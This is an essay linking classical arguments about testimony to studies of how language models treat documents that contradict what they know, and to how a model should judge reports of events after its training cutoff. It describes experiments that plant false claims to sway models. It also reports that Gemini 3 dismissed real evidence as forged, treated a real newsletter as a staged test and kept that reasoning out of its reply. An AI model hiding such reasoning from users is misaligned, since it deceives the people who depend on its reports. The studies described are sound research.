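Most people who hear a miracle story get it through a chain of reporters rather than from the witnesses, and Locke had said that testimony grows weaker with each repetition. Hooper calculated how fast it weakens. If every reporter passes on five sixths of the certainty he received, a story keeps 25/36 of full certainty at second hand and 125/216 at third hand. He compared this to money payable in the future. At 6% interest, a sum due in twelve years is worth about half as much today, and a story likewise loses about half its certainty after twelve people have each passed on 100/106 of what they received. If each of them kept the story for twenty years before telling it, that loss would take 240 years.

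John Craig used a calculation of this sort to predict the Second Coming in a Latin treatise of 1699, later published in French as *Principes mathématiques de théologie chrétienne* (2011). According to Earman, he estimated how quickly the evidence of the Gospels was weakening and assumed that Christ would return before it lost all its value. Laplace, who thought the analysis faulty, reports that Craig expected the return within 1,454 years.

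Laplace also showed that as a chain of witnesses grows longer, the hearer's probability for the reported event approaches what it was before he heard anything. In his example, the witnesses pass on the news of which number was drawn from an urn. In the limit, the hearer would be as likely to hear the story if it were false as if it were true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and only the prior is left. A long chain can therefore remove the only reason for believing in an extraordinary event, while a commonplace event remains probable without the testimony.

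Hume discussed such chains in his *Treatise of Human Nature*. As Earman describes it, he was answering a "celebrated argument" against Christianity, that testimony passed down a long enough chain must lose all its force. Hume replied that the links between the Gospels and their modern readers are all of the same kind and depend on the fidelity of printers and copyists. It isn't clear why their being alike should help, since losses compound whether or not they are equal. His mention of copyists is more useful, because copyists change so little. If each storyteller has a one in ten chance of changing the main point, the point has less than an even chance of surviving seven retellings. If each copyist has a one in 10,000 chance of spoiling a given sentence, the sentence has a 99% chance of surviving a hundred copyings.

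Copyists do better because they have the words in front of them, while a storyteller has to remember what he heard. He may also make the story more remarkable to entertain his audience, whereas a copyist gains nothing by skipping a line. Copyists sometimes alter a text on purpose, but scholars can often find the change by comparing copies, which they usually can't do with a conversation because it leaves no record.

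Hooper applied this to written history. If a copy lasts a century and each copying keeps 100/101 of the certainty, a text takes about 7,000 years to lose half its credibility. He added that several agreeing lines of copies could make a story more certain after all that time than any one of them had made it at the beginning. This is possible if the lines go back to different witnesses. If they all go back to one man, their agreement can show what he wrote, but not whether it was true. A thousand printed copies of one edition aren't even a thousand independent records of his words, since they usually share the same misprints.

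## How language models weigh reports against stored knowledge

Experimenters can restart a conversation with a language model as often as they like, changing how surprising the report is or how eminent its source, which nobody can do with the king of Siam's conversation with the ambassador. In the usual experiment, they ask a model a factual question and note its answer. Then they ask again, this time with a document that gives a different answer, and record which of the two answers the model gives.

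*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two early results that seemed to conflict. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues replaced the right answer in passages with a wrong one, and seven models kept to their stored knowledge about 47% of the time. In 2024 Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models adopted it about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata thinks the quality of the passages explains the difference. If someone changes only the name in a passage, the rest still describes the original person, and a model can detect the mismatch. Locke's tests of testimony include whether the parts of an account agree. Xie and colleagues' tests support Jeripity Venkata's explanation. They gave both kinds of passage to the same models, which mostly resisted the swapped answers and accepted the fluent passages.

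A changed answer isn't always a sign of persuasion. Jeripity Venkata cites Cheng and colleagues (2024), who found that six models disregarded what they had learned in training in more than 60% of cases when any passage came before the question, even an irrelevant one.

### Famous facts and obscure ones

Jeripity Venkata tested five newer models on 450 questions, mostly about who directed or wrote something. The questions are split into three equal groups by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, which roughly indicate how often the fact appeared in a model's training data. For each question, a program picked a wrong answer of the right type and put it in an unqualified statement, for example that David Nutter directed a film actually directed by Gus Trikonis.

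Some conversations contained only this statement and the question. In others, the model had already given its own answer, and the user said that a new source disagreed. A third version, run on 100 of the questions, included an instruction for the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the planted answer.

| Model | Statement alone, famous subjects | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
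|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

When the statement stood alone, most models adopted it almost every time, even for famous subjects. Once they had committed to an answer, every model except Gemini gave it up much less often if the subject was famous. DeepSeek kept its answer less often than its low figures suggest, because about a quarter of its replies in this version gave neither answer.

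GPT-5.5's earlier answer made it less likely to switch only when that answer appeared in the conversation as the model's own turn. It switched 84% of the time in that case, but 98% of the time when the user wrote "You said" and quoted the answer. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the commercial models treat such a quotation as one more thing the user has told them. For the two open models, Llama and DeepSeek, a quotation from the user was enough to reduce switching, to 70% and 80% from about 85% and 96% when the statement stood alone.

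Many of these switches replaced one wrong answer with another, since without any document GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek only 40%. Llama switched much more often when its first answer was wrong (83%) than when it was right (57%), but the other models showed little difference.

Accepting a false statement can also be good reasoning. Every statement in the experiment was false, but the models had no way of knowing that. Suppose a model gives its own guess about who directed an obscure film a 30% probability and divides the other 70% evenly among 1,000 other directors, including Nutter, who gets 0.07%. It then reads that Nutter directed the film, in a source that is right 99% of the time and whose errors fall evenly on the wrong names. As in Price's lottery, the source would rarely name Nutter by mistake, so his probability rises to about 99%. If the model had started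 out 99.9% sure of its own answer, the same statement would raise Nutter's probability only to about 9%. So a hearer who follows Bayes' theorem should also resist more on famous subjects.

### Answering from a document without believing it

The instructions made more difference than anything else in the experiment. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the document, all five gave the planted answer essentially every time. When Claude was shown the same statement but told to use its own knowledge, it gave the planted answer 7.6% of the time. That instruction also came with a warning about errors, which may explain some of the drop.

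These results make it hard to tell from a model's answer how far it accepts a report. If asked what the ambassador had said about Dutch water in winter, the king of Siam could have answered that it turns hard and still thought the man a liar. A statement followed by a question looks like a reading exercise, and a model may answer it as one, so the figures near 100% for a statement on its own may have little to do with credulity.

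Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, built their experiment around this problem. They first looked for each model's stored answer by asking a question in several wordings. They kept the answer only if the model gave it every time and rejected the alternative. Then they set five tasks on the same material:

- copy out the sentence in a passage that answers the question
- answer from the passage alone
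- answer from stored knowledge alone
- report both the passage's answer and the stored one
- answer from two passages that disagree

Researchers tested GPT-5.2 and five much smaller open models. A contradiction between the passage and the model's stored answer hardly affected copying. But it made the models do worse when they had to answer from the passage alone or from stored knowledge alone. The instructions changed which source the models mostly used, but the other source still interfered.

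The same interference can spoil automatic marking, in which one model checks another's answers against a key. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the question is whether a person can treat a toothache at home, and the correct answer in the key is yes. A model also answered yes, but it repeated advice from its passage to polish the tooth with sandpaper and apply motor oil. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous, although its task was to compare the answer with the key. On a sample of 50 answers, GPT-4o's agreement with a human marker was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.90 between two human markers.

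### Strange reports

Hume held that a report is less credible the more unusual the event it describes. Wu, Wu and Zou tested something similar in *ClashEval* (2024) by giving language models documents with claims that were false by different amounts. The models adopted a claim less often the further it was from the truth.

Sun and colleagues compared plausible contradictions of a model's stored answer with absurd ones. One of their questions is about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If the model's stored answer is that a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact made the grooves, a plausible contradiction is a passage that attributes them to the gravity of Mars. An absurd one says a witch held a dance party there for tiny aliens.

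GPT-5.2 shows the effect most clearly. When it had to answer from stored knowledge and the passage agreed with that knowledge, it was right 89.2% of the time. A plausible contradiction cut its accuracy to 33.7%, and an absurd one cut it to 71.8%. Hume would expect a sensible hearer to resist the absurd passages better, as GPT-5.2 did, but they still lowered its accuracy by 17 points on a task in which it should have ignored them.

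The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the event's strangeness, because the passages also differ in origin. The plausible ones came from existing collections of questions with more than one defensible answer, whereas GPT-4o wrote the absurd ones by degrading other passages. A model could reject the dance party because it is improbable or because the text reads like a joke. The king of Siam similarly judged his witness by the story. It isn't a mistake to take an absurd story as a sign of an unreliable witness, but this is different from doubting the event because of its low prior probability.

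Strangeness also had less effect in some other tasks. Sun and colleagues found no strong preference for the more plausible passages when models had to answer from the passage alone or report both answers. With two conflicting passages, where a good answer mentions both sides, all six models scored higher when the contradiction was absurd. GPT-5.2's score rose from 59.7 to 66.6.

In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, some statements were absurd by chance. One named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king of around 1800 BCE, as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Another credited *Breaking Bad*, a television series that began in 2008, to John Farrow, a film director who had died decades earlier. Llama resisted both. Such absurd statements were a minority of the 60 it resisted when they were presented alone, and most of the rest concerned facts it had answered correctly without help.

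### The speaker's wording

A witness can state the same claim firmly, tentatively or on someone else's authority. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) measured how much such differences in wording affect whether a language model accepts a false claim. They wrote 3,462 false claims, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 ways each, for a total of 65,778 versions. After each version, they asked a model about both the true answer and the false one, in this example whether Paris was the capital and whether London was. They counted the model as persuaded only if it said no to Paris and yes to London, and they excluded facts it had got wrong beforehand.

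They tested 18 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and analysed the 16 that knew enough of the facts. Averaged over these 16, the following wordings ranked significantly higher or lower in persuasiveness than expected by chance.

| More persuasive | Less persuasive |
|---|---|
| Talking as if to a child ("Okay sweetie, so...") | Counterfactuals ("If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany...") |
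| Commands ("Remember that...") | Reports of someone's belief ("My brother believes...") |
| Formal language | Weak claims ("might be") |
| Appeals to an authority | Rhetorical questions ("Isn't London...?") |
| Suppositions ("Suppose...") | |
| Emotional appeals | |

Some of these differences are reasonable. A speaker who says that London might be the capital commits himself to less than one who says that it is. A report of a brother's belief is hearsay, which Locke also ranked below a witness's own report. The counterfactual doesn't assert that London is the capital, so ignoring it is the correct response.

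A supposition doesn't assert the claim either, yet it was one of the more persuasive forms. This is probably the reading-exercise problem again, with the models answering the question within the supposition, much as a person would if asked, "Suppose London is the capital of France. Is Paris the capital?"

The effect of baby talk or emotional language is harder to defend. Nobody has shown that people who say "sweetie" are more often right about capitals, so the tone shouldn't change the likelihood ratio. Naming a reference book should change it if speakers who name one are usually telling the truth, but a liar can easily name one too. Neither the word "definitely" nor sarcasm made a significant difference, though sarcasm should have been among the least persuasive wordings, since a sarcastic speaker usually means the opposite of what he says.

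Du and colleagues ranked the wordings, so a significant result doesn't necessarily mean a large one. Their largest model had about 30 billion weights, and their sentences came from templates. Within the Gemma and Llama families, larger models were generally harder to persuade. Models trained further to follow instructions were also mostly harder to persuade, although the Qwen3-8B version with this training agreed with the false claims about 18 percentage points more often than the version without it. The trend for size may not hold for the largest models, because GPT-5.5 and Claude readily adopted planted answers on the easier terms of Jeripity Venkata's test.

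Repeating a report can affect a model's answer as much as changing its wording. Sun and colleagues added explanations to some plausible passages of why the passages disagreed with the model's stored answer. To check whether length alone explained any effect, they also repeated the original passage until it was about as long. When models had to answer from the passage, repetition helped them about as much as the explanation, or more. The remaining errors leaned towards whichever answer appeared most often. If a model treats each copy as further support, it is making an error, because the copies all come from the same witness.

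### Working out what follows

Accepting a report also means revising other beliefs that depend on it. A king who came to believe in ice would have to expect hard winters to keep Dutch ships in harbour. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 yes-or-no questions that required the models to combine a stated premise with what they already knew. Guessing would be right half the time.

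Accuracy was between 90% and 100% when the premise agreed with stored knowledge. It fell to between 60% and 75% when the premise added something new. In one example, the premise was that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, and the question was whether heavy rain improves his health. When the premise contradicted stored knowledge, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. Extra training on 160 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy to about 90% on new premises but barely helped with those that contradicted stored knowledge.

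Some of the contradictory questions are hard to mark. One pairs the premise that excessive rain makes deserts expand with the question of whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. The expected answer is "yes", because deserts suit cacti, but "no" is also defensible, because so much rain would rot them. Both models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Still, the results suggest that a model may repeat a surprising report correctly when asked about it and then fail to use it in the next inference.

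### Planted falsehoods and true news

In most of these experiments the document is false, so a model that adopts its answer makes a mistake unless its instructions tell it to use the document. But when a document truthfully reports an event after the training cutoff, the stored answer is out of date, and a model that keeps it is mistaken.

A test that uses only falsehoods can't distinguish good judgment from stubbornness. Suppose one model accepts 98% of reports, whether true or false, and another accepts 20%. The second will look far better on planted falsehoods and far worse on true news, but neither can tell true reports from false ones. If half the reports are true, only half of those that either model accepts will be true. A third model that accepts 90% of true reports and 30% of false ones would do worse than the second on falsehoods and worse than the first on true news, but 75% of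 the reports it accepts would be true.

Results also depend on which facts a study asks about. The director of an old film doesn't change, so a document that contradicts a correct answer about the director must be false. News is mostly about things that do change, such as who holds an office. Jeripity Venkata found that a subject's popularity predicted a model's resistance to a document, but the number of edits to the subject's entry in the database Wikidata did not. However, Marjanović and colleagues had found in 2024 that a fact's changeability mattered more than popularity, using questions that included who is currently prime minister. The rule that models resist documents more when the fact is famous may therefore not hold for news.

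Kortukov and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing how models handle true news. According to Sun and colleagues, Kortukov's team used real documents and found that models corrected their answers more reliably than artificial tests suggest. However, a model was more likely to keep its wrong answer if that answer appeared anywhere in the document. This could be a serious problem with news, because an article about a new prime minister nearly always names the old one.

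None of the four recent experiments shows whether models revise their beliefs as Bayes' theorem requires, because they record answers, not probabilities. If a document lowers a model's confidence in its stored answer from 95% to 55%, the odds fall from 19:1 to about 1.2:1, but the model will probably give the same answer and the experimenter will record no effect. A fall from 51% to 49% could change the answer and count as complete persuasion. To test a model against the theorem, an experimenter would need its probability for the event before and after the report, and the probability it assigns to receiving the report if the event had not happened.

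### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. He had early access to the model, and The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025) says the conversation took place the day before the model's public release. In a post on X, quoted at length in the review *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, Karpathy says that the model refused to believe him and "kept inventing reasons" why he must be tricking it.

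Karpathy then gave Gemini articles and images from what it took to be the future. Gemini replied that he had faked them with generative AI. It argued that real Wikipedia entries were generated and listed the "dead giveaways". When he showed it results from Google Image Search, it pointed to tiny details in the thumbnails as signs that a computer had made them. Eventually he realized he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he turned it on, Gemini searched the internet and accepted that he had been right.

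Karpathy's evidence had the same weakness as the witnesses' testimony in Ahmed's sealed cells. Every article and picture reached the model through him, and someone able to forge one could forge the rest. If a model initially assigns a much higher probability to forgery than to the year being 2025, more articles from the same person won't reverse that ranking. The search results came through a tool whose output Karpathy didn't write, so forgery by him was a much less plausible explanation.

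A language model may still doubt a true report after searching for it. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reproduces summaries of Gemini's reasoning before it answered questions about recent events. After searching for news of the American vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show*, Gemini called the real results "almost certainly simulated" and concluded that someone was testing it.

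In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair describes asking Gemini to edit her newsletter about recent events in AI. According to the summary of its reasoning, Gemini thought it had to treat her nonfiction as "a purely fictional scenario" set in 2025, and it doubted that GPT-5 was real. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reports that Gemini then returned its suggestions with no hint of this reasoning. The usual experiment would have counted the reply as acceptance because it didn't contradict the newsletter.

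Karpathy's explanation was that he might have been using an earlier version with a stale system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer puts before a conversation. If the prompt gave an old date, the model had to weigh the developer's date against his. A stale prompt can't explain Blair's case, because her system prompt gave the correct date and Gemini doubted that too. She suspects that Google trained the model on so many tests that it came to treat everything as one. Gemini may also have expected any text about late 2025 to be invented, because almost everything written about that period before its training cutoff was fiction or forecast.

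Karpathy's account shows that a leading model could reject a true and ordinary fact and explain away each new piece of evidence for it. It doesn't show how often this happened or whether the version Google released would have done the same. People are also more likely to post about a model that denies the year than about one that accepts it. The press coverage adds little, since The Hans India and Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) both rely on his post. Storyboard18 does mention other users who also struggled to convince models of facts such as who a country's leader was. These reports, with Blair's, make it less likely that Karpathy's experience was a fluke. To find out how common the problem is, someone would have to give the same model many true articles from after its cutoff, mix in forged ones of the same kind, and compare its answers with search switched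 on and off.

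## What a model should conclude from a report of a later event

Suppose a user tells a language model with no search tool about an event after its training cutoff. The model has no stored knowledge of the event, but that counts against the user's report only if the training data would have mentioned the event had it happened.

### What silence shows

Suppose a user tells a model trained on data up to March 2026 that an earthquake destroyed most of Chicago in 2019. If this had happened, the training data would contain an enormous number of pages about it, so their absence is excellent evidence that the user is wrong. If the user says instead that the earthquake happened in June 2026, the training data would contain no reports of it whether or not it happened. The absence of reports then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds. The model should still doubt the story, because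 such earthquakes are very rare in Illinois.

The table gives invented figures for a few cases, assuming that a model never recalls an event that didn't happen.

| Reported event | Chance that the model recalls nothing if it happened | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Famous event two years before the cutoff | 1 in 10,000 | divided by 10,000 |
| Famous event in the last month before the cutoff | 1 in 2 | halved |
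| Village council vote two years before the cutoff | 98 in 100 | almost unchanged |
| Any event after the cutoff | certain | unchanged |

If the training data don't mention an event from the last month they cover, that is only weak evidence that it didn't happen, because people write about a famous event for years and the data include only the first few weeks of that writing.

A model may also be wrong about when its training data ends. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, one user reports that GPT-5.4 gives its cutoff as June 2024, and another says it can supply news up to June 2025 without searching. If both are right, a model that trusted the stated date and was told of a famous event from early 2025 would ignore the fact that it had no record of the event, when it should count that heavily against the report.

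A model that answers "That has never happened" makes a different mistake, because it counts months it knows nothing about as months in which the event didn't happen. Millican points out that Hume would make a similar mistake if he counted Jesus among the dead whom people have observed to stay dead.

Training data can still give a model indirect evidence about later events. Cities win the right to host the Olympic Games years in advance, so a model with no record of preparations in a city has good reason to doubt a user who says the Games were held there in September 2026. The data can also support a report. Astronomers had predicted a total solar eclipse over Spain for 12 August 2026, so a model whose training data ends in March 2026 should be almost certain that it took place.

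### What can change after the cutoff

If a user says that engineers have built a machine that runs for ever without fuel, the model should be about as sceptical as it would have been on the last day its training data cover. A law of nature that held in March should still hold in September, and inventors have falsely claimed to have built such machines for centuries. Physicists might discover that the law is wrong, so the probability that the report is true isn't zero, but a few more months raise it very little.

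Time can't change a settled past fact either, such as who won the battle of Waterloo. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, quotes an Anthropic instruction that relies on another such fact, a song's publication date. Claude Fable 5.1 may reproduce lyrics first published before 1929, but it must go by what it knows of a work's date "rather than the person's say-so". A user who wants the lyrics has an interest in giving an early date, like Laplace's witness who had bet on number 79.

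Other facts do change, such as who holds an office or which system scores highest on a test. Suppose an office changes hands once every five years on average, and a change is equally likely at any time. A model's stored answer then has about a 10% chance of being out of date six months after its training cutoff, and a 45% chance after three years. A model that doesn't know today's date should assume that a good deal of time has passed since its cutoff. If its developer releases it four months after the cutoff and people use it evenly for two years, the average conversation happens 16 months after the cutoff.

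A model can confuse a settled fact with one that has changed. Willison (2026) reports in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that earlier prompts for Claude included wording to stop it from denying that Donald Trump was president based on its information about the 2020 election. The result of that election is settled, but it doesn't determine who is president now. Anthropic dropped the wording for Opus 4.7, whose cutoff came a year after Trump's second inauguration.

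### Old reports against a new one

The king of Siam had seen his own rivers, but a language model gets almost all its stored knowledge from what people wrote. Campbell had argued that a hearer learns most of mankind's experience from other people, and a model depends on them even more. It has no experience of the world to set against a user's testimony in the way Hume described, so it can only weigh older testimony against newer.

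The older reports have some advantages, since many people wrote them, editors checked some of them, and hardly any of the writers were trying to influence this conversation. But a report about an earlier date doesn't by itself contradict one about a later date. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based environments in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the goal. People could solve all the environments, while the best AI systems scored below 1% as of March 2026. If someone reports a score of 62.7% that September, both reports can be true.

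A model that accepts the foundation's score for March has as much reason to accept its score for September, provided the foundation really published it. The user is only passing the September score on, and Locke thought testimony grew weaker at second hand, so the model has to judge the user's reliability more than the foundation's.

A model is poorly placed to judge a report by Locke's tests. The king could remember who had told him something and how that person had behaved, but a model often can't tell which document a fact came from, let alone whether its author was honest. It can check some claims by arithmetic or for consistency with one another, but it can't test strangers' directions by walking to the harbour, as the traveller did.

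### A score of 62.7%

Suppose a user tells a model trained on data up to March 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in September. The best score the model knows of is about 0.5%. The report is true. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that score with the Standard harness, which is software that connects a model to the test and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The model can't look this up, so it needs a prior probability and a likelihood ratio to judge the report.

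A model could estimate the prior from other benchmarks. Suppose the best score started below 1% on a hundred comparable tests. If it passed 60% within six months on one of them, the prior would be about 1%, and if it did so on five, about 5%. People will disagree about which tests are comparable, so a more exact figure would be hard to justify.

To estimate the likelihood ratio, the model has to consider how often users would falsely report such a score. As with Millican's comet, the exactness of the 62.7% figure isn't a reason for suspicion, because a user who invents a score would be unlikely to choose that exact number.

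Suppose 98% of users are sincere. One in 1,000 of them would mention the score if a system had achieved it, and one in 200,000 would mention it by mistake if none had. The other 2% are writing fiction, testing the model or trying to deceive it, and one in 1,000 of them would mention the score whether or not a system had achieved it. Across all users, the report would appear in 1 conversation in 1,000 if it were true and in about 1 in 40,000 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 40.

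With a prior of 1%, the odds rise from 1:99 to 40:99, so the probability is about 29%. With a prior of 5%, it is about 68%. Neither probability justifies a flat yes or no.

| Users who aren't sincere | Likelihood ratio | Probability from a prior of 1% | Probability from a prior of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 67% | 91% |
| 2% | 40 | 29% | 68% |
| 10% | 9.6 | 9% | 33% |

If 2% of users are insincere, they produce four fifths of the false reports. Even if sincere users never made a mistake, the ratio couldn't rise above 50. Similarly, a small chance that witnesses share a source limits how much their agreement can prove, however many of them there are.

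The report easily passes Millican's revised maxim, since 1 in 40,000 is far below 1%, but this doesn't settle the question. Hardly anyone mentions a particular benchmark score in a conversation, true or not, so nearly every report about one would pass.

The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% resembles the sudden freezing that Hume thought an Indian could not have foreseen by watching hot water cool. A model that had seen only scores below 1% might likewise predict slow progress, but a score can jump even when the abilities behind it improve steadily. The foundation says that a player in ARC-AGI-3 must explore, infer goals, model how the environment works and plan. If a system must do all four correctly, and does each correctly 27% of the time, it succeeds overall about 0.5% of the time. At 58% each, the overall rate is 11%, and at 89% it is about 63%. The test also measures how efficiently a system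 acts, so this is only an illustration, but it gives a model a reason to take the jump seriously. Metal and coconut oil, which also harden as they cool, could have given the prince a similar reason to take the report of ice seriously.

The jump also looks larger to a hearer who missed the steps in between. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the Standard harness. Hume's description of water freezing includes no such intermediate step. A user who knew about Sol could have told the model about it.

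### Repetition and search

If the model's reply expresses doubt, the user may repeat his claim. A sincere user would probably do this, but so would a tester or someone playing a trick, so the repetition has a likelihood ratio close to 1. It might rule out a typing error. If the model treated each statement as coming from a new, independent witness with a ratio of 40, a prior of 1% would rise to 94% after two statements and to 99.8% after three.

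Ten web pages can have the same weakness. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, and Astra scored 99.9%. TNW reports that many articles, including its own launch coverage, compared this score with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. A model that read ten of these articles would find that they all agreed, but the comparison would still be unfair.

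Users can therefore give the model different figures without any of them lying. TNW reports a third score for Astra, 96.7%, using the adapter with reasoning effort set to none. An honest user could easily mix up these scores. The model should be more confident that some system scored far above 0.5% than it is in any particular comparison.

Peter Annet's advice was to go north and look at the ice. The closest a language model can usually come to that is to use its search tool. It will find only more testimony but, as with Gemini 3, from witnesses the user didn't choose.

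A search also makes the absence of evidence informative again, because ARC Prize's website should mention a September score that the training data couldn't have included. Suppose the model gives the report a 29% probability of being true and then searches the website. If a page confirming the score is 1,000 times as likely to appear when the report is true as when it is false, finding one raises the probability to 99.8%. If the search would find a true result 98 times in 100, finding nothing lowers the probability to below 1%.

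### Rejecting, accepting and suspending judgment

A developer could train a model to reject every report of a later event that it can't check. This would make the model hard to fool. People write stories set in the future, invent news to test models, and sometimes lie to make a model do something it otherwise wouldn't. A user might claim that the developer had relaxed its safety rules last month. A model that rejected all such claims would at least behave predictably, and the user could look up anything they needed to know.

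But if many users aren't sincere, the model should assign their reports a lower probability, as in the table, without treating them all as false. Even with a prior of 1%, denying the ARC-AGI-3 score would be wrong 29% of the time. Rejecting reports also becomes less accurate as the model ages, because more of what users tell it about offices, prices and products will be true and new to it. Rejection works best for claims about things that later events can't change, such as the result of Waterloo.

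A model has several reasons to accept a user's word about a later event. The user has lived through the months the model knows nothing about, and most people who mention the news while asking for help have no reason to invent it. Someone who wants a letter edited doesn't want to prove who the prime minister is first. Du and colleagues argue that chat assistants should adapt to users' beliefs more than systems that need to resist misinformation should. Reid's defence of credulity also supports accepting the user's word.

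A user may have heard a rumour and want to know whether it is true. If the model agrees only because he told it, it is repeating his own testimony, and he may mistake that for a second witness. With a prior of 1% for the ARC-AGI-3 score, the model would also be confirming something that was probably false.

The remaining policy is to suspend judgment and reason about what would follow if the report were true. The model could say that it can't confirm a score of 62.7%, that such a rise would be surprising but possible, and that if it happened, the benchmark could still distinguish better systems from worse ones, which it hardly could at 99.9%. This gives the user a useful answer without falsely confirming the report. The policy also suits the many reports that come inside a question. Du and colleagues give the example "When was the Eiffel Tower relocated to Berlin?", which takes the move for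 granted. A model can answer a question about the causes of a later event without confirming that the event happened.

Suspending judgment has drawbacks too. A model that adds a disclaimer to every mention of the current year is tiresome, and one that says only that it can't know treats a claim that is 1% likely the same as one that is 99% likely. It could give a rough probability instead. Models can also be poor at reasoning from surprising suppositions, as Yamin and colleagues found. And a supposition can do harm if the model acts on it. If the model must be 95% sure of a report before taking a risky step, and its prior is 1%, it needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,881, but the user's word has a ratio of only 40.

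Suspending judgment about the ARC-AGI-3 score fits the evidence best, provided the model says how surprising the report is. If a user reports a new prime minister three years after the cutoff, the model should come close to accepting the user's word. No single policy suits both of these reports as well as a claim that Napoleon won at Waterloo.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic instructs Claude to suspend judgment about reports of events after its cutoff that it can't verify. The 9 November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page that gives the prompt in English, puts the model's reliable cutoff at the end of May 2026. Claude "neither confirms nor denies" later claims that it can't verify without search. When someone asks who holds an office, it should give its most recent answer, note that this may be outdated and suggest a web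 search. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) contains the same rule with a cutoff of the end of January 2026, so Opus 4.7 could not confirm the March scores on ARC-AGI-3 without search.

Both prompts also tell Claude to answer as a highly informed person from the month of its cutoff would if talking to someone from today. This describes the problem well, but it fits awkwardly with neither confirming nor denying a report. A well-informed person who had missed six months of news would find some reports easy to believe and others absurd. If a friend told her a new phone had come out, she wouldn't refuse to take a position.

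Anthropic makes an exception for some news it supplies itself. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic says it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access three days later to comply with American export controls, and restored it on 1 July. All of this happened after the model's cutoff, and the prompt says Claude knows about it "only from this notice", but Claude should still confirm it if asked. It is reasonable for Claude to believe this surprising report from one witness because Anthropic knows when it suspended its own models and users can't normally write this part of the prompt.

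But a user can write a message that looks as if Anthropic sent it. According to the prompt, Claude should treat such text with caution, and Anthropic will never send reminders that reduce Claude's restrictions. If Anthropic keeps to this, a reminder that lifts a restriction cannot be genuine, however official it looks.

These instructions cover only part of Claude's use. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the published version is for some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that Anthropic doesn't publish, and none of these updates apply to the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. The prompts show what Anthropic wants Claude to do, but they aren't evidence of how consistently Claude does it.

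Other developers' published advice is less specific. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) lists expressing uncertainty among several ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors. Tabbit's *google official structured prompting agent workflow*, a third-party page, reproduces what it describes as Google's template for Gemini 3 Flash. The template tells the model that its cutoff is January 2025 and adds "Remember it is 2026 this year", so that the model will use the right date when it searches. A model with both dates can work out that at least eleven months have passed since its cutoff, and should expect to have missed a lot.

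### Where the model differs from the king

The king had believed the ambassador's other stories before he called him a liar. A model usually has no such history with a user, so it has to judge his reliability by how often users in general tell the truth. The conversation may provide a little more evidence, for example if he makes obvious mistakes about subjects on which the model has good information. Some products also provide evidence from earlier conversations. Anthropic lists settings that let Claude search past chats and build a memory from them, so a user could in principle establish a record of accuracy.

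In another respect the model is better placed than the king, who didn't know that his warm climate limited his experience of water. A model that knows its cutoff and today's date knows exactly which months are missing from its training data, as if the people of Sumatra had known from the start that a Muscovy winter might be different. It therefore has less excuse than the king for being sure that the speaker is lying.

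A model's wrong answer can also do more damage than the king's, because many users may mention the same event to it. If the model assigns 29% to each of a thousand unrelated reports and its figures are accurate, about 290 of them should be true. But if a thousand users all report the ARC-AGI-3 score and the model always denies it, its answers will be either all wrong or all right.

Reports from a thousand users who found the result independently would be strong evidence, but a model can't combine them if each conversation starts afresh. The king, by contrast, could have remembered the first Dutchman when a second came to court. Unless a memory feature or further training preserves what the model learned, it will give the score the same low probability when the next user mentions it. A developer can prevent this, as Anthropic did with its notice about June 2026, but only for events it has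 thought to include.
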